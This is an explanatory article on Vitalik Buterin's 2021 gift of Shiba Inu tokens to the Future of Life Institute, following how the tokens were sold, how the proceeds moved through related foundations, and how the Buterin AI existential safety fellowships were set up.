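# Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute and the AI existential safety fellowships it funded

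## How Buterin came to give Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a huge holding of a joke cryptocurrency named Shiba Inu to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small US charity that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI recorded the gift in its accounts at $665.8 million. It had spent less than half a million dollars the previous year. Some of the money later paid for research grants, as well as PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in AI safety named after Buterin. The makers of Shiba Inu had sent him the tokens unasked, as a marketing device, and he was in a hurry to get rid of them.

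### FLI before the gift

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the Tufts University scholar Meia Chita-Tegmark. They were concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. FLI prioritizes advanced AI among the possible causes and also works on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change.

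FLI became a funder in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk. It awarded $7 million to 37 research projects in a first round, and nothing on that scale followed. Its annual public tax returns (Form 990), collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show that spending peaked at just under $3 million in 2018 and fell to $468,809 in 2020. In 2020 FLI took in $482,479, held $2.36 million in assets and reported no salaries. Another $10 million would have covered more than 20 years of spending at that year's rate.

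### Tokens nobody asked for

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. It has its own currency, ether (ETH), but anyone can also write a program on it that issues new units, called tokens, and records how many each address holds. An address is roughly like an account number that everyone can see. Its owner needs a secret number, the private key, to spend from it, but other people can send tokens to it without the key or the owner's consent.

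An anonymous founder who went by Ryoshi launched Shiba Inu (SHIB) in August 2020, imitating Dogecoin, an older joke currency with a dog for a logo. Ryoshi sent Buterin half of the supply of one quadrillion tokens. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) quotes Ryoshi's explanation in a "woofpaper": "There is no greatness without vulnerability." Ryoshi's reasoning was that Shiba would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not sell.

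There were also practical reasons to give Buterin half the supply. Crypto projects often "burn" tokens by sending them to an address for which nobody has the key, so that fewer are left to trade. Shiba Inu's website described Buterin's half as burned, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*. The theory was that Buterin, who had 333,500 ETH, then worth about $1.3 billion, would never bother to sell. His name also helped with the advertising. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026) summarises the pitch as "Vitalik owns half our supply".

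In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview released in early June 2021, Buterin recalled that another project, Tellor, had done the same in late 2020, putting about $50,000 of its tokens in his wallet and then telling Twitter that he was a supporter. He publicly sold them as soon as he noticed. The dog tokens were harder to deal with because they went to his cold wallet, whose key never touches the internet. The laptop he needed was in Canada, and COVID travel restrictions kept him from reaching it. He did not know whether the senders had planned that or just got lucky.

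### Why a billion dollars of tokens is not a billion dollars

CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021) reported that SHIB reached a record price of $0.00003791 on 10 May 2021 and that the large exchanges Binance and Huobi had begun to list it. At that price, Buterin's half of the supply had a paper value of about $19 billion, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. That price is only what the last buyer paid, usually for a small amount. How much a large holder can raise depends on liquidity, which is how much of an asset the holder can sell before the selling pushes the price down.

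The effect is easy to calculate for Uniswap, the Ethereum exchange where Ryoshi had placed the other half of the supply. In Uniswap's basic design, people trade with a pool of two assets rather than with waiting buyers. A program holds the pool, say $x$ tokens and $y$ dollars' worth of ether, and sets the price so that $x \times y$ stays the same after every trade. Suppose the pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000 worth of ether, so that a token costs $0.10 and the product is 100 billion. If someone sells the pool another 1,000,000 tokens, it then holds 2,000,000, and ignoring fees, its ether must fall to $50,000 to keep the product the same. The seller gets the other $50,000 for tokens that were worth $100,000 at the starting price.

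| Tokens sold | Paper value | Cash received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,091 | $0.083 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0.025 |
| 9,000,000 | $900,000 | $90,000 | $0.001 |

No quantity of tokens, however large, can get more than $100,000 out of this pool, because that is all the money in it.

The example understates what a patient seller can get. Selling gradually brings in much more than selling everything in an afternoon, because new buyers put money back into the pool between sales and other exchanges have their own buyers. Even so, a holding's paper value can be far higher than what it would sell for. Buterin also held Akita Inu (AKITA), another dog token whose makers had copied the tactic. The Block put the paper value of 49 trillion AKITA at $443 million and estimated that they would fetch around $5 million on Uniswap.

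### The sales and gifts of 12 May

Buterin had already donated profits from another dog-themed cryptocurrency, Dogecoin. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had bought about $25,000 of it around 2016, sold half during a price spike for $4.3 million, and donated the proceeds to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. Within hours of that sale, the price fell from about seven cents to four. When he saw that the new tokens were worth billions on paper, he decided it would be a waste to leave them where they were.

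Buterin first had to recover his private key. He had split it into two numbers that had to be added together, so a thief with only one could not use it. Each was on a separate piece of paper, one with him and one in Canada. He called his family, who read him their number. In Malwa's account of his 2026 retelling, his stepmother goes into his closet to find a 78-digit number. Buterin typed both numbers into a new laptop. Before touching the dog tokens, he moved his own fortune of about 325,000 ETH to a new wallet that needs several people's approval to spend, and only then put the old key on his everyday computer. The process took two days, and he found it stressful, mostly because a bug in the new wallet could have lost him the ether.

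On Wednesday 12 May, Buterin started selling. The Block found from the public ledger that he sold 660 billion SHIB, 140 billion AKITA and 43 billion of a third dog token, Dogelon Mars (ELON). He also withdrew 13,291 ETH from a Uniswap pool, which brought the total to 15,719 ETH, or about $63 million. If that total is simply the withdrawal plus the sale proceeds, the token sales raised only around 2,400 ETH, or roughly $10 million.

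Buterin gave the ether away almost immediately. He sent 13,292 ETH, worth a little over $50 million, to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, received 1,050 ETH. The Methuselah Foundation, which funds longevity research, received 1,000 ETH and a batch of ELON. Charter Cities, which supports the founding of new cities with their own rules, received 500 ETH. Buterin gave the 49 trillion AKITA to Gitcoin, a grants programme for Ethereum projects.

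Buterin's largest gift by paper value went to India, where COVID-19 was then killing more than 4,000 people a day by the official count. Sandeep Nailwal, a founder of the crypto company Polygon, had set up a relief fund now usually called CryptoRelief. The fund had handed out $1.4 million worth of supplies in its first three weeks. Buterin gave it 500 ETH and 50.6 trillion SHIB, a tenth of his Shiba holding, worth more than $1 billion on paper. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly.

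The Block measured falls over 24 hours of 30% for SHIB, 50% for AKITA and 73% for ELON. A day later, McGregor and colleagues gave figures of 33%, 44% and 57%, and put the loss in SHIB's total market value at nearly $4 billion. Buterin had sold little more than 0.1% of his SHIB, so his selling probably explains only part of the drop. Traders had also just learned that half the supply was not out of circulation after all, and that a charity with strong reason to sell now held a tenth of that half. Some holders were furious with Buterin, though by his own count ten people were pleased for every one who accused him of a "rug pull", crypto slang for an insider selling their holdings at other investors' expense.

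### The last tenth

Late on Sunday 16 May, Buterin burned more than 410 trillion SHIB, 90% of what he had left, with a paper value of $6.7 billion. In a note attached to another transaction sent at the same time, he wrote, "I don't *want* to be a locus of power of that kind," and asked the makers of new coins to give them straight to charity next time. According to the note as CoinDesk quoted it, the remaining 10% would go to a "(not yet decided) charity" with values like CryptoRelief's (preventing large-scale loss of life) "but with a more long-term orientation".

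That charity was almost certainly FLI. If 410 trillion tokens was 90%, the other 10% was about 45.5 trillion. Dividing FLI's recorded $665.8 million by that number gives a price of $0.0000146 a token, close to the $0.000016 at which SHIB was trading on 17 May. FLI also fits Buterin's remarks to the Lex Fridman Podcast that a second group had received tokens after the Indian fund, and that he would not name it because he thought it wanted to announce itself. So the transfer very probably happened between 16 May and the start of June, though the exact day and number of tokens remain unconfirmed.

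According to the 2021 reports, Buterin gave 10% of his original SHIB holding to CryptoRelief, burned about 81%, and planned to give about 9% to the "long-term" charity. The two gifts were nearly equal, though he made them days apart. His own rough summary on the podcast, that he "donated a 20% and dumped 80%", is consistent with these figures, which also explain most of the differences between other accounts. Fridman, introducing the interview, said Buterin burned 90% and gave 10% to India, which leaves nothing for FLI. Malwa, retelling Buterin's 2026 version, says he sold what he could and split the rest equally between CryptoRelief and FLI, which leaves out the burn.

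### Why FLI, and whose idea it was

The one specific reason Buterin has given for choosing FLI is that it showed him a roadmap covering all the major existential risks, along with what he called "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives", the second meaning work to help people reason and find out what is true. Malwa reports this from a post Buterin wrote in March 2026, nearly five years later and during a public disagreement with FLI, which may have influenced his account. His account is consistent with the request for that kind of charity in the note of 16 May 2021.

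Buterin planned little of the gift in advance. Four days after the first donations, he had decided what type of recipient he wanted but had not chosen a specific one. He also did not know how much money the tokens would bring in. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had no idea whether the market would crash after $1 million of sales or allow $200 million, and he later said that he had expected FLI to get $10–25 million. He gave tokens instead of cash because he had no easy way to sell more himself. He thought he might have missed the chance altogether if he had hesitated longer, since crypto prices crashed a few days after many of the donations.

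AI was one of several causes Buterin gave to in 2021. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said that when he got the Shiba tokens he "fully identified as EA". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of its members rank AI risk near the top. But he described his 2021 donations as a "pretty broad spray", with the largest share going to global public health, and contrasted this with the heavy focus on AI among effective altruists in Berkeley. He said his approach to charity was to "half-ass" every philosophy of it at the same time. This fits his gifts of 12 May, when GiveWell received 13,292 of the more than 16,000 ETH he gave away and CryptoRelief received 50.6 trillion SHIB. His later gift to FLI, though, was nearly as large as CryptoRelief's and far larger than GiveWell's.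 His gift of about $4 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows that he already took AI risk seriously enough to fund work on it.

Some effective altruists have wondered whether they prompted the donations. Members of Facebook groups about speculative investing had noticed the tokens in early May, and several tried to reach Buterin, directly or through people close to him. He started giving less than two days after they posted their threads. One of those involved later wrote that they were unsure how much influence they had had. The timing suggests they had little, because Buterin took two days to recover the key and so had probably begun recovering it before the threads could have reached him. He also already sympathised with effective altruism and needed little persuading that GiveWell was a good place to send money. The group members may have slightly influenced his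 choice of recipients that week, but there is no sign that they had any part in his choice of FLI.

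## What the gift was worth and where the money went

Some accounts value the gift to FLI at $665 million, the paper value of the tokens around the time FLI received them. Others value it at about $500 million, which is roughly what FLI got by selling the tokens.

### From $665 million to about $500 million

If Buterin gave FLI about 45.5 trillion SHIB, as the size of his burn implies, the tokens were worth $1.7 billion on paper at the record price of 10 May 2021 and about $730 million at the price of 17 May. According to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, FLI records contributions at fair value when it receives them. For an asset that trades on an active market, US accounting rules generally set fair value at price times quantity, with no discount for a holding too large to sell at that price. The recorded value is therefore the paper value on the day FLI received the tokens.

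FLI reported it on its public tax return, Form 990, for 2021. Intellispect, a website that sets out such returns line by line, shows $665,882,523 in noncash contributions, which most people shorten to $665.8 million. FLI's total revenue for the year was much lower:

| Line of the 2021 return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions, including the tokens | $670,530,459 |
| Investment income | $2,559,652 |
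| Loss on asset sales | −$123,558,439 |
| Total revenue | $549,531,672 |

The loss appears there because Form 990 counts gains and losses on sales as revenue. If FLI records a token at $1.00 and sells it for 80 cents, the return shows a $1.00 contribution and a 20-cent loss. The return has a single figure for all asset sales, so it doesn't show how much of the $123.6 million loss came from the tokens. If all of it did, FLI turned its $665.9 million of SHIB into about $542 million. FLI also ended the year with $123.9 million under "other assets", which could include unsold cryptocurrency. If all of that was unsold SHIB at its recorded value, FLI had raised about $418 million in cash by December.

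Buterin's own figure lies between the two. In a March 2026 post quoted by the crypto exchange MEXC, he wrote that "they managed to cash out something like $500M", which is 20 times the most he had expected.

FLI raised much more than it could have by selling quickly into a thin market. CryptoRelief, which had a similar number of tokens to sell, told Fortune in May 2021 that it was hard to know what they would be worth in dollars. The line items in FLI's return do not show who sold its tokens or how long the sales took. But SHIB rose far above its May record in October 2021, so a net loss for the year suggests that FLI had sold most of its tokens before then. Proceeds of 75–80% of the recorded value also suggest that it sold gradually or found large buyers.

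### $525 million leaves the balance sheet

FLI's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 show that over that year FLI granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations, lost $150.8 million on investments and spent $6.3 million on its own programs and management. It earned $4.4 million in dividends and interest and received $21,898 in donations.

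The investment loss equaled 28% of what FLI had at the start of 2022. About $90 million of it came from selling assets, which is why ProPublica lists FLI's revenue that year as minus $85.6 million. Most of the rest was a fall in the value of assets that FLI had not sold. Shares and cryptocurrency both fell in 2022, and the accounts do not separate the losses on each.

The losses of 2021 and 2022 add up to $274.4 million, or 41% of the gift's recorded value, but this overstates how much money FLI lost. The 2021 loss probably comes mostly from the gap between the paper value of the tokens and what buyers would pay for them, so FLI never had that money. In 2022, FLI did lose money, on assets it could mostly have held as cash.

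The $372.7 million in grants is also misleading, because at least half of it went to organisations related to FLI. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists 2022 grants from FLI of $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation, a total of $187.6 million. Its grant descriptions call both recipients related organisations.

That leaves $185.1 million. The other grants on Kindora's list that could belong to 2022 come to $13.2 million at most, so the list does not account for at least $171.9 million. FLI described in general terms how it used the gift in its entry in the EU's transparency register, where groups that lobby the EU's institutions describe their funding. *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, summarises the entry as saying that FLI converted most of Buterin's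 donation into an endowment and used the rest for a multi-year grant program on existential risks. Most of $500 million is more than $250 million, which is more than the two foundations received, so some of the missing money probably also went to organisations that hold and invest it.

### The Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation

An endowment is money that a charity keeps and invests to pay for its work over many years. In the strict sense, a donor has forbidden the charity to spend the original sum. FLI's money is not restricted in this way. FLI's current *Finances* page refers to "funds functioning as an endowment", an accountants' term for money that a board has chosen to treat as an endowment and can later decide to spend. On its return for 2024, which Siviq reproduces in full, FLI even answered "no" when asked whether it or a related organisation holds any endowment,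 including one of this looser kind. The word seems to describe how FLI uses the money rather than the money's formal status.

Much of this money is in the Lightcone Foundation, a charity in Sparks, Nevada, formed in 2022. Its first return, also on Siviq, shows that it received the $162.6 million from related organisations, $112.6 million of it as publicly traded securities. At the end of the year it had $147.6 million in investments, including $6.5 million in hedge funds, and $100 in cash. It had no employees, and its four directors, Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, were also four of FLI's five directors.

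Lightcone made one grant in 2022, of $10 million, to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in California. According to the return, Lightcone set up a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors the distribution of the funds". A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money, while the contributor recommends how to grant it. FLI had given the same charity $10 million in 2021 "in support of FLI's mission". The two grants were described in nearly the same words, so FLI's probably went to a donor-advised fund too. Outsiders have a hard time following money through such a fund because the contributor's return names only the sponsor, and the sponsor does not have to publish which account paid for which grant.

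The Future of Life Foundation received the least money of the three, and Cause IQ, another database of returns, shows that FLI's $25,025,000 was all it received in contributions in 2022. Legally, though, it is at the centre of the group. FLI and Lightcone are both "supporting organizations" of it, or charities set up to support another charity, and FLI's 2024 return lists the same mission for both. US tax law treats a supporting organisation as a public charity and spares it the stricter rules for private foundations. The group may have this structure because charities often qualify as public by raising money from many sources, which would be difficult for FLI, since almost all of its money comes from one donor.

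### Why FLI looks poor and spends a lot

At the end of 2024 FLI had $6.3 million in assets, enough for about four months at that year's rate of spending. At the end of 2025 it had $5.7 million, enough for about six weeks. FLI can hold this little because Lightcone holds investments and sends money when FLI needs it. The table combines figures from FLI's tax returns and accounts, in millions of dollars.

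| Year | Contributions | Of which from Lightcone | Grants to organisations | Total spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | – | 13.4 | 16.1 | 537.2 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | – | 372.7 | 379.0 | 11.8 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 4.25 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 21.05 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 5.7 |

Almost all of the $21,136,620 in contributions that FLI reported for 2024 came from Lightcone. Kindora lists a $21,050,000 grant from Lightcone to FLI, and FLI's return shows exactly that amount from related organisations. Everyone else gave $86,620. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page gives this as $85,000 from "individual and new donors" and says that FLI covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. The two descriptions are consistent because accountants treat Lightcone as a separate donor, while FLI's page treats Lightcone's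 money as FLI's own reserve. According to FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024, Lightcone's contribution arrived as investments, and FLI sold investments through the year to pay its bills.

FLI received $4,874,714 in contributions in 2023, including $4.25 million from Lightcone. The remaining $624,714 exactly matches the 2023 income that InfluenceWatch found in FLI's EU register entry, where FLI reported that one person had given $600,000 of it. In 2025, donors other than Lightcone gave less than $37,000.

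Adding up these tables can count the same dollars twice. When FLI set up Lightcone in 2022, the transfer appeared as a grant by FLI. When Lightcone sent $70.5 million back between 2023 and 2025, the money appeared as contributions to FLI, which then granted some of it out again. Of these transfers, only FLI's later grants could move money outside the group, and some of those went to related organisations.

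FLI's page lists 49% of its 2024 spending, rounded to $17 million, as "grants to other organizations", and describes its numbers as approximate and unaudited. The audited figure is $7.3 million out of $17.4 million, or 42%. The difference is probably a matter of definition, since the share comes to 49% if the $1.2 million FLI spent on "contracts and awards" counts as grants.

### FLI as a funder

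FLI grew quickly after the gift but spent only a small part of it each year on outside projects. In 2021 it had four employees. Apart from the $10 million for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, its largest grant that year was $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "improved truth-finding tools". It gave $120,000 to The Future Society, a think tank, for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. FLI's *2021 Grants* page also lists pilot funding for Wise Ancestors, a platform for conservation and genome sequencing. FLI also announced a $25 million grants program in 2021, to be paid out over several years.

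By 2024 the Future of Life Institute had 29 employees. Its grants that year included $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for a study of AI's effect on global risk, and $620,000 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation received $2.5 million for projects including Encode, an AI advocacy group, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The institute paid its officers about $514,000, up from nothing in 2020.

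Spending then rose by more than two and a half times in 2025, to $46.2 million. Grants accounted for $26.7 million of that, or 58%. FLI also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, three times as much as in 2024, and $5.0 million on payroll.

It is not clear how long the group can keep spending at this rate. Kindora lists Lightcone's assets as $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. If that is right, Lightcone's assets had grown since the end of 2022 despite about $46 million in grants, so its investments must have done well. But its $45.2 million grant to FLI in 2025 was about a quarter of those assets. Without more gifts or high returns, Lightcone could repeat it only about three more times, so FLI is no longer spending at a rate that would preserve an endowment. Other organisations may hold more of Buterin's money, including the part of the 2022 grants missing from Kindora's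 list.

### How the size became public

FLI's tax return for 2021 disclosed the sum but not the donor, because public copies of such returns omit contributors' names. Readers could guess the donor, since FLI had already named its fellowships after Buterin. Few people outside the field seem to have made the connection until 26 March 2024, almost three years after the gift, when Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon headlined "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". InfluenceWatch cites the article for the figure of $665.8 million, along with a report in the trade publication Philanthropy News Digest. By then FLI was lobbying for AI regulation in the United States and Europe, and its critics took an interest in who was paying for it.

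FLI's current *Finances* page calls the gift "widely-reported" and Buterin "our largest donor by far". It does not state the amount.

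## How the fellowships were set up and announced

On 3 June 2021, FLI announced a $25 million grants program to reduce existential risk. The program was to run for several years and include fellowships in Buterin's name. FLI opened the first fellowships that September, for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers working on AI.

### The $25 million program

The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* page dates the program's announcement to 3 June. Some accounts give July because Gilgallon (2021) repeated the news to subscribers on 2 July in the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*.

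In the announcement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited "the generosity of cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community". The community had no say in the gift, but the cash came from people who bought SHIB. FLI promised to pay its grants in ordinary money. The announcement did not give the size of the gift, so readers could not tell from it that $25 million was less than 4% of the gift's recorded value.

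The program had four aims:

1. Reduce existential risk directly, for example by making sure that increasingly powerful AI is aligned with humanity's interests.
2. Avoid things that raise the risk by destabilising the world. FLI's examples included nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an arms race in autonomous weapons.
3. Support institutions and activities that help countries cooperate.
4. Develop shared, hopeful visions of the long-term future, so that countries have something to cooperate towards.

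Only the first aim mentions AI; the other three are about cooperation. FLI reasoned that technology is not zero-sum and that humanity will most likely thrive or fail together. The four aims are close to the mix of existential risk and "pro-peace" work that Buterin later said had attracted him to FLI.

FLI planned two kinds of grant. Shiba Inu Grants would pay for research, education, and other projects that served any of the four aims. Buterin Fellowships would pay to train people. Academic grants of either kind could go to computer science, behavioral science, or policy and governance.

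The $25 million covered both kinds, and FLI does not seem to have set aside a fixed part for fellowships. On an episode of FLI's podcast released on 18 October 2021, the host asked how much was available for the two fellowships then open. Daniel Filan, who led that part of the program, answered that they shouldn't spend more than $25 million, "but I actually don't have a particular budget". He did not expect to run out of money for really good applicants. The episode's description refers to a "$25M multi-year AI Existential Safety Grants Program", so readers could easily mistake the total for the fellowship budget.

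### From the June plan to the September launch

In June, FLI tentatively planned for the Buterin Fellowships to include summer programs for high school students, summer internships for college students, and graduate and postdoctoral fellowships. It gave details only of a postdoctoral fellowship in AI safety, which would fund computer scientists for three years at institutions of their choice.

In September, FLI launched that fellowship and added one for PhD students. FLI's list of grant programs includes no school program or internship, so FLI apparently dropped those ideas or never got to them. The list also has no program called Shiba Inu Grants. FLI has made many project grants since, but it lists them by year or subject, as with its ten grants for research on nuclear war, and does not say which of them, if any, the $25 million funded.

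FLI started with people at the beginning of their careers because, Tegmark said on the podcast, almost no professors wanted to work on AI safety, and those who did could already get money from other funders. FLI would therefore pay for PhD students and postdocs in the hope that they would go on to supervise others. As a postdoc, Tegmark himself was drawn to questions that most of his senior colleagues thought were worthless. A five-year Packard Fellowship later let him work on what he cared about, and he said it did more for his career than any other funding.

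PhD students in computer science often depend on a supervisor's grants, which are tied to particular topics. A student who arrives with five years of fellowship funding costs the supervisor little and can more easily choose the topic. Tegmark told applicants to approach professors and offer themselves as "a free postdoc or a free grad student". To help applicants find supervisors, FLI also set up an AI Existential Safety Community, a public list of academics interested in supervising such work. Filan argued for the list on the grounds that students could easily find out who worked on, say, language processing, but not who would supervise research on existential safety.

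FLI announced the fellowships on Tuesday 21 September, according to CoinDesk's *Future of Life Institute to Launch Vitalik Buterin Fellowships* (2021). The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, shared the news two days later. On 28 September, Eryk (2021) still wrote in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* that the $25 million program would launch "in the coming weeks". That text was probably written earlier, since the same newsletter advertises a job with a deadline of 20 September. Applications were due on 29 October for the PhD fellowships and 5 November for the postdoctoral fellowships. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, stressed that applicants and host universities could be anywhere in the world.

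FLI widened eligibility for the PhD fellowship within two weeks of the launch. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) described the fellowship as aimed at people starting a PhD in 2022, "not at existing PhD students". By 4 October, FLI also accepted existing students who would not otherwise have funding to work on AI existential safety, such as those whose current funding tied them to another subject.

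FLI also changed the stipend, though exactly how is unclear. The Center for Human-Compatible AI described it as a flat $40,000 a year. By 4 October, FLI was offering to pay whatever stipend the student's program set, up to $40,000, and to adjust the amount to local conditions outside the US, the UK and Canada. But CoinDesk had already reported "up to $40,000" on 24 September, so the cap may have existed from the start.

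### What a fellow receives

The terms for the first fellows, as Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, gave them, were:

| | PhD fellowship | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, with extensions possible | Three years, subject to a satisfactory progress report each year |
| Stipend (US, UK, Canada) | Up to $40,000 a year | $80,000 a year |
| Tuition and fees | Covered | – |
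| Research costs, such as travel and computing | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

CoinDesk took the $40,000 to include tuition, which would have made the fellowship much less generous, because tuition alone costs more than that at some US universities. But the Future of Life Institute's current *Technical PhD Fellowships* page lists tuition and the stipend as separate benefits. It is less clear whether the $10,000 for research is yearly. The Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it was, and FLI's original wording, which listed it under "annual funding", suggests the same.

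FLI refunds shortlisted PhD candidates' application fees for up to five programs. In the first round, it also invited them to a session on which research groups would suit them. Postdoctoral applicants have to find their own mentor, usually a professor at the host university, who must commit in writing to supporting their research on AI existential safety, according to a Harvard notice to applicants.

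### What counts as AI existential safety

FLI's definition of AI existential safety research has two parts. The first covers research on "the most probable ways in which AI technology could cause an existential catastrophe", such as human extinction, and on which types of research could minimize the risk. The second covers technical research that could, if successful, help humanity reduce "the existential risk posed by highly impactful AI technology to extremely low levels".

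Under the first part, a fellow doesn't have to build anything. FLI's examples include listing technical problems and arguing that solving them would make AI less dangerous. Arguing that an existing list of such problems is misguided also counts, so the fellowship can fund criticism of the field.

The second part is harder to apply. For example, FLI counts interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI system, only to the extent that it helps people work out whether the system could cause an existential catastrophe in situations unlike any it has encountered. A project that only studied how a model recognizes dog breeds would probably not qualify, but a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its overseers probably would, since FLI gives deception as an example of the behavior that research should prevent.

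Research on preventing self-driving car crashes, or on removing racial bias from software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, does not automatically qualify for the fellowships. FLI calls such research valuable but outside their scope because the harms are not existential. It also excludes research that only makes AI more competent, such as improving models that generate text or images.

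All of these excluded kinds of work can still count if they belong to "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying them to minimize existential risk". A student working on collisions could therefore apply by arguing that the same method would help to control far more powerful systems. This gives the reviewers a lot of discretion, since they have to decide whether the plan is serious or was added only to get the money.

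### The first fellows

Almost 100 people from 18 countries applied in the first round, according to the *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021). A panel of 25 outside academics chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, or about one applicant in eleven. If Filan was right that money would not run out, the panel rejected the others on merit or fit.

Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker with its own AI fellowship, had chosen five of the same PhD students as FLI. The two organisations split the cost of those five equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) page.

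| Fellow | Institution | Research | Cost shared with Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | University of Cambridge | Inferring rules from behavior; limiting side effects | Yes |
| Stephen Casper | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Interpretable and robust AI | No |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich | Safety of systems that learn by trial and error | Yes |
| Erik Jenner | UC Berkeley | Aligning very powerful AI with human values | Yes |
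| Zhijing Jin | Max Planck Institute | Language processing for social good; causality | Yes |
| Erik Jones | UC Berkeley | Robustness of future machine learning systems | No |
| Alexander Pan | UC Berkeley | Alignment; resistance to attacks; detecting anomalies | No |
| Johannes Treutlein | UC Berkeley | Whether AI objectives hold up in new situations | Yes |
| Nisan Stiennon (postdoc) | UC Berkeley | Agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems | No |

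Five of the nine were at Berkeley, where Stiennon joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Two were in continental Europe, although CoinDesk later said the PhD fellowship was for students in the US, the UK or Canada.

FLI announced the fellows as a group on 20 July 2022, but at least one award was already public. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' notice, *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship* (2022), is dated 4 May. Some of the Shiba Inu community had been furious with Buterin a year earlier for selling, but he thanked the community when he replied to a tweet announcing the fellows. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022) quotes his reply: "Big thanks to the Shiba Inu community, whose cryptocurrency made these fellowships possible."

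FLI ran a second round that autumn on the same terms. Chen and Jin, two of the first fellows, advertised and recommended it. Jin has since become an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, the kind of career Tegmark had hoped the fellowships would produce. FLI's list of results includes many papers from Jin's lab. Some are plainly about safety, such as one on making language models resist harmful requests. Others, such as a study of how countries differ in moderating online content, would fit FLI's definition only under the exception for work that is part of a larger plan.

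### The fellowships in late 2026

Applications for the most recent round closed on 21 November 2025 for PhD students and 5 January 2026 for postdocs. FLI now lists 17 PhD fellows and four postdoctoral fellows. Eight of the PhD fellows were in the first class, and each later class has had two or three.

Sources give slightly different totals because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) updates its list of fellows. In August 2026 the list had 15 PhD fellows. FLI later added Joie Zhang at the University of Washington and Lisa Thiergart at Oxford in a new class of 2026. It also moved Yawen Duan from the class of 2023 to the class of 2026 and changed Duan's listed university from Cambridge to Oxford. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page lists nobody after the class of 2024.

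If every fellow received the full US stipend for the full term, plus $10,000 a year for research, 17 PhD students would cost $4.25 million and four postdocs $1.08 million. Tuition varies a lot, but even at $50,000 a year for every PhD student, it would bring the total to only about $9.6 million, some of which Open Philanthropy paid. The technical fellowships have probably committed well under half of the $25 million in five years.

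FLI now runs the fellowships "in partnership with the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF)", but does not explain what BAIF contributes. Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* describes the same partnership in the latest round. BAIF is a US charity that makes grants by invitation. A machine-written summary in the charity database Impala puts its 2024 grants at $360,300, to two recipients. That would not have covered a year of stipends for the fellows then on FLI's list, so BAIF is unlikely to have been the main funder that year.

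The biggest change to the terms is that fellows must now agree to give half of their gross pay to charity, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they take a job at certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity. FLI wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". The condition applies to companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as humans and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

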